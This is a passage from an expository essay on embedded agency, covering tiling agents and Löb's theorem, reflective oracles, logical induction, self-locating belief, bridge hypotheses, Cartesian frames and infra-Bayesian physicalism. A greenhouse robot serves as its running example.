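By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves this only if it already proves that $b$ is safe. The robot would therefore have to check in advance every action its successor might take, which defeats the purpose of a successor that can work things out for itself. Adding the missing principle to $T$ would not help, because a theory that proved its own reliability for every action would prove every action safe, including opening the vent in a hard frost.

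Researchers say that a design *tiles* if agents of that design will build more agents like themselves. Without tiling, an agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the principle that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, let $T_2$ add the same principle about $T_1$, and so on. An agent that uses $T_5$ can approve one that uses $T_4$, but the sequence ends at $T_0$, after five successors.

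The robot could also limit the length of its successor's proofs. For any fixed length, $T$ can prove that the conclusions of all proofs up to that length hold by listing the proofs and checking each one. But this method requires a much longer search from the robot than from the successor it is checking. *Working through a small tiling result* traces the failure of its own example to the same problem, that a proof of fixed length has to show that the conclusions of later proofs of any length hold.

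An agent that trusts its successors too readily can face the *procrastination paradox*, raised in a comment on *Tiling Agents*. Suppose the robot has to replace its air filter at some point. Every day it proves that it can leave the job to tomorrow's robot, because tomorrow's robot will act only on a proof that someone will replace the filter. Tomorrow's robot reasons the same way, and nobody ever replaces the filter. Such an agent can prove that an action will achieve its goal and still be wrong.

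Probabilistic agents avoid Löb's obstacle because they do not need proof that a successor's actions are good. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, their theorem assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs. The latter paper also derives a version in which an agent that is slightly wrong about its future self's best choice loses only a correspondingly small amount.

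### Reflective oracles

Logical omniscience may be impossible when two agents each try to predict the other. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that have each other's source code. If each tries to predict the other by running its program, neither will finish, because each will simulate the other simulating it without end. No other method would let both predict correctly either, since whichever player was about to lose would switch.

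Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, solve this with an imaginary device, an oracle that programs can consult. A program gives the oracle the text of a program $M$ and a fraction $p$, and asks whether $M$ will print 1 with a probability greater than $p$. $M$ may consult the same oracle. The oracle's answer $O(M,p)$ is 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no", and it has to satisfy

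$$\Pr(M=1)>p\ \Rightarrow\ O(M,p)=1,\qquad \Pr(M=1)<p\ \Rightarrow\ O(M,p)=0.$$

If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

This exception removes the contradiction in self-prediction. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether its own probability of printing 1 is above 70 per cent, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above 70 per cent, the oracle would answer yes and the program would always print 0. If it were below 70 per cent, the oracle would answer no and the program would always print 1. Both cases are impossible, so the probability must be exactly 70 per cent, which the oracle achieves by answering yes 30 per cent of the time.

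Without the exception, the oracle's answer would jump from 0 to 1 at the threshold, and a contrary program could leave it with no consistent answer. Random answers allow probabilities between 0 and 1, which restores the fixed point, as a coin toss did for the robot that acted against its own forecasts. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can meet the condition for every program at once.

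Their agent uses the oracle to compare two actions, 0 and 1. Let $u_0$ and $u_1$ be the expected utilities of the actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program $E$ that prints 1 with probability

$$\frac{u_1-u_0+1}{2}$$

and asks the oracle whether this is more than one half. If the answer is "yes", it takes action 1. With $u_0=0.8$ and $u_1=0.5$, for example, the probability is 0.35, so the agent takes action 0. It never has to run $E$, which may describe a world that contains other agents of the same kind.

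In matching pennies, let heads be action 1, and let $r$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. The formula gives $q$ for the first player and $1-r$ for the second. If $q$ were more than one half, the first player would always choose heads, so the second would always choose tails, and $q$ would be 0. If $q$ were less than one half, the first player would always choose tails, so the second would always choose heads, and $q$ would be 1. Therefore $q$ is one half, and a similar argument shows that $r$ is too.

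Fallenstein and colleagues prove that their agents always play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. The agents do not need a special category for players in their description of the world, since other agents are programs like everything else in it.

### Learning to predict one's equals

The players in matching pennies know each other's programs from the start. Bayesian players without this knowledge can learn to predict one another if their initial beliefs give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this condition a *grain of truth* in 1993. It is hard to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set. The set of all computable strategies is not enough for AIXI, because AIXI's own strategy is not computable.

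Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein gave the first general solution in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), using the strategies that programs with a reflective oracle can compute. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends and corrects this work.

Some programs never halt, so they may leave part of the probability unassigned. Suppose a program prints "open" with probability 0.3, prints "shut" with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle has to assign "open" a definite probability from 0.3 to 0.5 and give "shut" the rest. It can therefore turn every program into a complete strategy without solving the halting problem.

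Wyeth and colleagues prove two main results about learning:

- If Bayesian players know the rules of a game that they repeat forever, their play eventually comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium.
- If they do not know the game, or even that there are other players, they can use *Thompson sampling*. Each player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. The probability that a player's strategy is nearly the best response to the others then approaches 1.

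An earlier argument by Dean Foster and Peyton Young seems to rule this out. If we add a tiny random amount to each payoff in matching pennies, a player's two actions will almost never be exactly equally good. Rational players then have no reason to randomise, and players who do not randomise cannot both predict each other and act rationally. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set of games is countable, so it does not allow arbitrary random amounts. The oracle also influences the players' exact beliefs, which lets it make the two actions exactly equally good. The result therefore relies on exact ties, which would be hard to find in a physical system.

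No program can compute a reflective oracle's answers exactly, but at least one reflective oracle is *limit-computable*. For each question, a program can print an endless series of guesses that converges on the probability of a "yes", though there is never any indication of how close the guesses are. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an advantage over AIXI, which may be harder to compute. They add that an AIXI with a reflective oracle still models intelligence with unlimited computing power, so how it would treat improvements to itself is unclear.

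All the players must also use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for real people or machines. The assumption is easier to defend when an agent predicts itself, because the agent can use one oracle for both itself and its environment.

### Agents that predict their own actions

In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed *Self-AIXI*, an agent that is uncertain about its own strategy. It uses one model to predict its percepts and another to predict its own future actions. For each action it could take now, it estimates the reward it would get if it then behaved as the second model predicts. People reason like this when they consider whether they will keep up the training before deciding to enter a marathon.

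An agent that models its own actions must count the strategy that results from using that model among those it considers possible for itself. This is a grain-of-truth problem with one player. Wyeth and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle solves it. They do not prove that the agent ends up behaving as well as possible, and they note gaps in the earlier arguments that it does.

Self-AIXI treats its strategy and its environment as independent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. Each hypothesis its agent considers describes a whole *universe*, which includes the agent, its environment and any other agents. So what the agent learns about itself can be evidence about the others.

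For instance, suppose the robot's program is 1,000 bits long, and an instruction to use the same program for a second robot takes 20 bits. If shorter descriptions get more weight, the chance that the second robot has the same program is about $2^{-20}$, or one in a million. If the programs were independent, it would be about $2^{-1000}$. A little evidence that the robots behave alike could make it likely that they have the same program in the first case, but no realistic amount could in the second.

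This affects what an agent does in a prisoner's dilemma against its twin. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If the agent thinks its twin will make the same choice with probability $s$, whichever choice it makes, it expects $3s$ from cooperating and $s+5(1-s)$ from defecting. It therefore cooperates if $s$ is greater than 5/7.

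This rule, evidential decision theory, treats an action as evidence of what others will do. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents instead use causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it causes. They would defect against an identical twin, because defecting is better for them whatever the twin does. So an accurate model of oneself and one's twin doesn't determine how to act.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that if their agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, the agents' behaviour converges to a state in which each agent responds almost optimally given its own beliefs about the universe, including its beliefs about how far others resemble it. This is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, because those beliefs may be wrong about what would happen after actions the agent never takes. Meulemans and colleagues also construct agents that meet the grain-of-truth condition and consider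 every computable universe. These agents again rely on a form of reflective oracle.

### Logical induction

A computable reasoner cannot consult a reflective oracle or know everything that follows from its beliefs. It still needs opinions about calculations it has not finished, including its own. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that forms such opinions.

Every day, the algorithm receives a few more theorems from a slow but reliable prover. It then gives sentences prices between 0 and 1, which serve as their probabilities. We can think of a price as the cost of a share that pays 1 if the sentence is true. Suppose the algorithm always prices sentences of the form "the $n$th digit of $\pi$ is 7" at 0.2, for digits it has not yet calculated. About one in ten of these digits seems to be a 7, so a trader could sell a share in each sentence and make an average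 profit of 0.1 per share.

Garrabrant and colleagues require that no trader whose calculations are reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Their algorithm meets this requirement by simulating more and more traders and searching for prices at which those traders together can make almost nothing. A trader's orders may depend on the day's prices but cannot jump when those prices change slightly, so such prices exist by a fixed-point theorem.

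The algorithm is a program, so there are also sentences about its own prices. Consider the sentence "The price of this sentence today is less than 0.6." If the price were clearly below 0.6, the sentence would be true and a trader would profit from buying it; if the price were clearly above 0.6, a trader would profit from selling it. The price of such sentences therefore converges to 0.6 over the days. Each sentence is either true or false, but the difference between its price and 0.6 is too small for the algorithm to reliably determine which.

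The algorithm also assigns probabilities to its own future prices. Suppose it gives even odds that next year's price for a sentence will be 0.5 or 0.9. Today's price should then be about 0.7, since a trader could otherwise profit by buying now and selling next year, or the reverse. Similarly, the algorithm gives the sentence a probability of at least about 0.9, conditional on next year's price being above 0.9.

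So the algorithm trusts its future self, which a proof-based agent cannot do in general. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this trust, because the algorithm never has to prove that whatever it comes to believe is true. It only expects its later beliefs to be right about as often as the probabilities it assigns them indicate. These properties hold more closely over time, but nobody can say in general how long the algorithm must run before they hold closely.

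The algorithm is also far slower than the traders it has to resist. A comment on *Embedded World-Models* extends this into an objection to ideal theories in general. An ideal reasoner surveys all practical strategies, but any agent we can build is just one of those strategies, so the ideal cannot explain why that agent does well or badly. Another comment replies that a perfect chess player would search every possible continuation. That isn't feasible, but searching a few moves ahead and estimating the rest works well. The example shows that an ideal can suggest a practical method. The objector can fairly answer that much of the method's success then depends on the quality of the estimates, which the ideal does not address.

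### Programs and beliefs, but not whole states

The three constructions represent different things about the agent, at different costs:

| Construction | What the agent represents of itself | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-based agent | Its program and what its theory can prove | It cannot in general trust a successor that uses the same theory |
| Agent with a reflective oracle | Its program and the probabilities of its actions | It needs an oracle that no program can compute exactly, and other players must share it |
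| Logical induction | Its program and its present and future beliefs | It is extremely slow, its guarantees have no deadline, and it does not choose actions |

None of these agents has a full record of its current state. A logical inductor can assign a probability to the sentence "Bit 5 of my memory will be 1 at step one million", but like the robot with the seven-bit log, it has no room for an up-to-date copy of its entire memory.

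A deterministic agent's program and inputs determine its later calculations, but not the physical state of the machine that carries them out. These constructions therefore support predictive capture, and accessible capture of whatever the agent can work out about itself, but not physical capture. Their inputs are already symbols, so they provide no evidence for or against semantic capture.

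## How does an agent find itself and its observations in its model of the world?

The philosopher John Perry followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him that he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with every lap, until Perry realised that the sack was in his own cart and stopped to fix it. Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, asks what he came to believe then. He had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. Believing that John Perry was making a mess would not have made him stop either, unless he also believed that *he* was John Perry.

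The word "now" raises the same problem. A professor who knows that a meeting starts at noon may still be sitting in his office at noon, and get up only when he comes to believe that the meeting is starting now. Perry calls such beliefs *locating beliefs*, and they add self-locating information. Two lost campers can agree with every sentence in their guidebook and still disagree about which lake is in front of them.

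An agent with a model of the world can be lost in the same way. The greenhouse robot might have a perfect map of a site with forty robots, but it could not use the map to decide whether to open its vent until it knew which robot it was.

### A world with a marked position

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. Learning more facts about the world cannot help, because they already know them all.

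Someone might reply that each god does lack a fact. Perhaps there is another possible world exactly like theirs except that the gods have traded places, and neither god knows which of the two worlds is his. Lewis answers that even if the gods were told which world was theirs, neither would know which of its two mountains he lives on.

Lewis's remedy is to change what beliefs are about. On the usual account, a belief narrows down the set of worlds that might be the actual one, and the gods have narrowed it down to a single world $w$. On Lewis's account, a belief narrows down a set of pairs, each made up of a world and one of its inhabitants. The gods are then left with

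$$\{(w,\text{tallest}),\ (w,\text{coldest})\},$$

and a god who learns that he lives on the tallest mountain can cross out the other pair. W. V. Quine had earlier suggested something similar, a *centred world*, which is a world with a marked point in space and time. According to Lewis, decision theory hardly has to change. The agent assigns probabilities and utilities to pairs instead of worlds.

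Perry's example of Lingens shows why an agent needs the pairs. Lingens is an amnesiac lost in a library. He is either on the sixth floor at Stanford, where the way out is down, or on one of the lower floors of the Widener library, where the way out is up. He has read in the books that there is a lost amnesiac in each. If both go down, one gets out and the other doesn't, so Lingens cannot evaluate going down by asking how good that world would be. But if he thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that he is the one at Stanford, he can work out that going down has a 70 per cent chance of success.

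Storing a marked position as another symbol is not enough for an agent to find itself in its model. Perry considers a similar remedy, in which "I am making a mess" is true for some people at some times and false for others. He objects that another shopper could believe the sentence was true for Perry without having any reason to look in their own cart. Likewise, both gods could write $(w,\text{tallest})$ on a tablet and agree that it describes one of them.

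Lewis says that to believe something is to ascribe a property to *oneself*. Perry distinguishes what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same state, which leads them to check their own cart, but each has a belief about a different person. On both accounts, how an agent uses its symbols determines where it is located in its model. Lewis compares an encyclopedia to a map without a dot marked "location of this map". Such a map is incomplete but not misleading. The dot would be correct only if someone hung the map in the right place.

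### Is self-locating information special?

Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, defend the thesis of their book *The Inessential Indexical* that people can act without beliefs about "I" or "now". They explain actions without citing such beliefs. The robot's action could likewise be explained without mentioning that the robot is in bay 7. It opens vent 7 because it aims to keep bay 7 below 30 degrees, and its model puts bay 7 at 35 and predicts that opening the vent will cool it.

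They also argue that Perry's cases are less unusual than they look. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Inessential Indexical*, they argue that Perry has shown only that we can't be sure an explanation of an action stays true when we replace "I" with another expression. The same is true of ordinary names. Someone who wants Mark Twain's autograph may ignore Samuel Clemens if she doesn't know that they are the same man.

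Torre and Weber reply in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles* that objective information can solve the puzzle about names but not the puzzle about the self. Anyone could tell the autograph hunter the fact she is missing, but the two gods already know every fact about the world.

The explanation of the robot's action also omits the wire from its program to vent 7. The program did not have to locate the robot because the engineer who ran that wire had already done so. Suppose that two robots have identical programs and memories, and that both have broken thermometers. One is in an overheated bay and the other in a freezing one. Each can send only the command "open", which goes to the vent its wire is connected to. Both have a complete plan of the site, but a robot that cares only about its own bay cannot decide whether to send the command without a probability that its own command will reach the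 hot bay. Cappelen and Dever are therefore right that an agent can act without locating beliefs, but it can do so only if something else has located it.

### Bridge hypotheses

AIXI's designer similarly located its observations by giving it percepts through a labelled channel. Even the 2025 agents of Meulemans and colleagues, which consider whole universes, start from a history already divided into actions and percepts. An agent that describes its world in physical terms also needs a way to find the source of its inputs in that description. Its model may consist of atoms, but its inputs are symbols such as "21", and a list of every atom's position does not show which atoms produce the "21".

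A bridge hypothesis makes this connection. Rob Bensinger, in *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013), explains the idea with an imaginary agent called Cai, whose inputs are groups of four colours. Each colour is cyan, magenta or yellow. Cai supposes that it is the middle tile in a three-by-three grid of black, white and grey tiles, and that the four colours come from the tiles to its south, west, north and east. Two hypotheses fit everything it has seen so far:

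| | How the tiles look to Cai | How the tiles change |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, and there are further rules and exceptions for black tiles |
| Hypothesis B | The same, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades |

Hypothesis A has a simpler bridge but more complex physics than hypothesis B. They predict different colours in future, so the agent might be able to decide between them with more data.

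An engineer could instead build in one bridge as a fixed rule. Bensinger objects that engineers are never certain how a machine's inputs arise from physics, and that its hardware may change. If someone moves the robot's sensor from the air to the soil, a robot with a fixed rule will keep treating the sensor's readings as air temperature.

### What it costs to point

Bridge hypotheses can be scored by length, as algorithmic probability scores programs. If describing the world takes $\ell(\text{world})$ bits and describing the bridge takes $\ell(\text{bridge})$, the hypothesis gets a weight of

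$$2^{-(\ell(\text{world})+\ell(\text{bridge}))}.$$

Suppose the world is a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 positions, and the robot's sensor could be at any of them. There are $2^{20}$ positions, so pointing to one takes 20 bits. If the grid and its laws take 500 bits to describe, the world and the pointer take 520 bits together. The bridge also has to include a rule for turning the temperature at that position into a symbol.

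Counting both parts prevents a hypothesis from explaining everything with its bridge. Suppose the robot's log is 1,000 bits long. A very short program can print every possible 1,000-bit string, including the log, but specifying which string is the log takes 1,000 bits, as many as writing it out. Bensinger gives the example of a universe that consists of a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of its atoms to some complex experience. Such a bridge resembles Putnam's mapping from the states of a rock to the states of a program, because both must list their connections one by one and so get longer with every new observation.

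Penalising complex bridges too heavily causes the opposite mistake. The agent then concludes that the world consists of things shaped just like its own inputs, because that makes the bridge trivial.

It isn't obvious how to weigh the complexity of the physics against the complexity of the bridge. Suppose hypothesis A takes 100 bits for the physics and 20 for the bridge, and hypothesis B takes 90 and 28. B is shorter by 2 bits, so it gets four times the weight of A. If the engineer counts each bridge bit double, A comes to 140 bits and B to 146, so A gets 64 times the weight of B. Bensinger's sequel, *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014), lists this among the risks of treating bridges as a separate kind of hypothesis.

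The language used for pointing also affects an agent's beliefs about where it is. If the language has a 4-bit name for the corner of the grid and 20-bit names for everywhere else, a robot that cannot tell the corner from some other position will consider the corner $2^{16}$, or 65,536, times as likely as that position.

In the sequel, Bensinger considers whether an agent could manage without bridges. He thinks probably not, because an agent needs both beliefs and inputs that change them, and something has to connect the two. The one possible exception he names is *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent chooses in advance how to respond to each possible input instead of revising its hypotheses. He leaves open whether this solves the problem. Such an agent would still have to know which events in the world its responses control.

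A comment on the sequel adds that a complete bridge hypothesis should include the physical conditions under which an agent stops receiving data. A pointer to the thermometer does not specify those conditions. The robot could know exactly where its readings come from and still predict that they will continue after someone melts its processor.

### Cartesian frames

Bridge hypotheses start with inputs and look for their place in the world. Cartesian frames start with possible worlds and have no input symbols at all. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a frame over a set $W$ of possible worlds as a triple

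$$C=(A,E,\cdot),$$

where $A$ is the set of the agent's options, $E$ is the set of the environment's options, and the dot is a function that takes each pair $(a,e)$ to a world $a\cdot e$ in $W$. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes this as adding a first-person perspective to a third-person list of possible worlds.

For example, suppose a timer turns the greenhouse heater on or off, which makes the greenhouse hot or cold. The robot has four options:

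| Robot's option | Heater off | Heater on |
|---|---|---|
| Always open the vent | cold, open | hot, open |
| Always shut it | cold, shut | hot, shut |
| Open it only if hot | cold, shut | hot, open |
| Open it only if cold | cold, open | hot, shut |

A property of the world is a set $S$ of worlds, such as the two in which the vent is open. Scott Garrabrant, who developed the framework, calls a property *controllable* if the agent can both ensure it and prevent it. This means that the agent has one option that leads to a world in $S$ whatever the environment does, and another that always leads to a world outside $S$. The robot controls whether the vent is open, since it can open or shut it in any environment. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) extends this definition to many agents, each with its own options.

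A property is *observable* if the agent can carry out every policy that depends on it. Formally, for any two options $a_0$ and $a_1$ there has to be an option $a$ such that, for every $e$ in $E$,

$$a\cdot e=\begin{cases}a_0\cdot e & \text{if } a\cdot e\in S,\\ a_1\cdot e & \text{if } a\cdot e\notin S.\end{cases}$$

The robot observes whether the greenhouse is hot, because the table has a row for every way the vent's position can depend on the temperature. Without a thermometer, the robot would have only the top two rows. It couldn't open the vent when the greenhouse was hot and keep it closed otherwise, so it would no longer observe whether the greenhouse was hot.

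No property can be both observable and controllable if the environment has at least one option $e$. Suppose that $S$ were both:

1. Since $S$ is controllable, some option $a_1$ ensures it and some option $a_0$ prevents it.
2. Since $S$ is observable, some option $a$ gives the same world as $a_0$ whenever $S$ holds, and the same world as $a_1$ whenever it does not.
3. If $a\cdot e$ is in $S$, it equals $a_0\cdot e$, which is not in $S$. If $a\cdot e$ is not in $S$, it equals $a_1\cdot e$, which is in $S$. Both are impossible.

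Option $a$ would have to make $S$ true exactly when it was false, like Ismael's box, which flashes the opposite of what someone predicts.

### Observation depends on the division

The frame above treats the whole robot as the agent and the timer and heater as its environment. We can divide the same greenhouse differently. If the agent is only the vent's motor, its options are to open and to shut. If the robot, timer and heater together are the agent, it can choose any of the four worlds, and the environment has just one option. The status of each property changes with the division:

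| Agent | The greenhouse is hot | The vent is open |
|---|---|---|
| Motor | neither | controllable |
| Robot | observable | controllable |
| Robot, timer and heater | controllable | controllable |

So in this theory, something is observable only relative to an agent that someone has marked off from the rest of the world. Moving the boundary between agent and world can turn something the agent observes into something it controls, whereas moving von Neumann's cut was supposed to leave the predicted reading unchanged.

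Whether heat is observable also depends on how finely we describe the worlds. Suppose each world includes which of the four programs the robot is running. The robot then cannot copy "always open" when the greenhouse is hot and "always shut" when it is cold. To match both worlds exactly, it would have to be running the "always open" program if the greenhouse was hot and the "always shut" program if it was cold, but it runs the same program in either case. Heat is no longer observable, although the robot and its thermometer work as before. To get the observation back, we have to merge worlds that differ only in the robot's program. Garrabrant and colleagues provide a function for this kind of merging, but it doesn't determine which differences to ignore.

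Unlike the definition of observation in most formal models, this one depends on what an agent can do with information, not on what it registers. It requires only that the agent be able to match its options to the property. A camera that records the temperature but has only one option has nothing to match, so every property counts as observable for it, even with its lens covered. The match must also be perfect. If the robot's thermometer were wrong one time in ten, the robot would not observe whether the greenhouse was hot, though it could still observe whether the thermometer *read* hot. Frames are therefore better suited to comparing the powers of different agents than to describing what a particular observation contains.

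### Which programs does the world run?

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel try to let an agent find itself without a labelled input channel or a fixed division. When an infra-Bayesian agent has no basis for assigning an event a single probability, it considers a set of probability distributions and chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result across the set.

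Each of the agent's hypotheses covers both the results of computations and the physical state of the world. One hypothesis can describe the physical state in terms of tiles and another in terms of quantum fields. Roughly speaking, a mathematical construction called the *bridge transform* then determines which computations the world runs.

A simplified case gives the idea. Suppose a program prints either 0 or 1, and the robot has no idea which. On the hypothesis "linked", a lamp is on only if the program prints 1. On the hypothesis "stuck", the lamp is on whatever the program prints:

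| The program prints | Lamp if "linked" | Lamp if "stuck" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | off | on |
| 1 | on | on |

If "linked" is true, the physical world contains the program's result, which is a reason to say that the world runs the program. If "stuck" is true, the lamp provides no such reason. Like Chalmers's reply to Putnam, this test depends on what would have happened otherwise, so it needs an agent that is uncertain about the program's result. If the robot already knew that the program prints 1, only the bottom row would remain, where the two hypotheses agree. The full construction needs more than ordinary probabilities, because if it used only those, it would imply that the world is more or less always running every program.

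The agent has the text of its own program, as a quine does, so it can look for that program among the computations the world runs. It can then replace the claim "my input is 21" with "the world runs my program on a history that ends in 21", which doesn't require labeling any physical event as "input".

This changes the problem of the two robots with broken thermometers. They run the same program on the same history, so both do whatever it answers. Without knowing which robot it is, the agent can ask what would happen if its program answered "open". The hot bay would cool and the freezing one would get colder. But the agent also cannot care only about its own bay, because nothing in its description of the computation identifies either bay as its own. Someone who thinks such a preference makes sense will say that the theory has left out the self-locating question instead of answering it.

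The theory has a more serious difficulty with preferences. Its *monotonicity principle* implies that an agent can never consider the world worse for running an additional computation, but most people would rather that nobody ran a program that simulates torture. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy calls this apparent conflict the strongest objection and writes that every known solution "requires biting a strange philosophical bullet". The review still describes the theory as Kosoy's best guess about how an agent should reason about a world that contains it. Learning is also a problem, because an agent cannot in general find out which physical hypothesis is true if testing one might do irreversible damage.

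### What the modeller still chooses

An agent can partly locate itself by acting and checking where the effects appear. Suppose each of the 1,048,576 positions on the grid has a lamp, and the robot's model shows them all in real time. Once a second the robot switches its own lamp on or off at random, then looks for the position in the model that matches. If the other lamps also flicker at random, each second rules out about half of the remaining wrong positions. After 20 seconds about one wrong position is left, and after 30 the chance that any is left is about one in a thousand. Perry could have found himself in a similar way, by standing still and noticing that the trail had stopped growing.

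The engineer still chose the language in which the robot describes positions, and this language may favour some of them, but evidence can correct that bias. If the language initially makes the corner 65,536 times as likely as the robot's true position, 16 flashes are enough on average to cancel the advantage. Evidence cannot correct a wrongly labelled input channel, because the agent has no hypothesis on which the label is wrong. So it is better to put the modeller's choices into the agent's initial beliefs, even though this does not remove them.

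Evidence cannot correct every choice. If two robots have the same program and the same inputs, and their lamps flash in step, no observation favours one position over the other, so the initial weights on the two positions never change. Evidence also cannot correct where a Cartesian frame divides agent from environment, since the frames that treat the motor, the robot or the whole greenhouse as the agent are all accurate. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, someone has to supply the agent's preferences and its initial range of hypotheses, but the agent can then work out where its program runs.

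The robot's experiment also relies on a wire that is not in its model, which carries the command "switch on" to the robot's own lamp. If an engineer copied the robot's entire memory into a robot at another position, the sentence "I am at position 7" would be false in the second robot. Lewis makes the same point about people with Heimson, a madman who believes he is the philosopher David Hume. Even if Heimson's head matched Hume's in every way that matters to what he believes, Hume would be right and Heimson wrong. A string alone therefore cannot capture an observation indexically, because whether it locates its owner correctly depends on where it is and what it is connected to.
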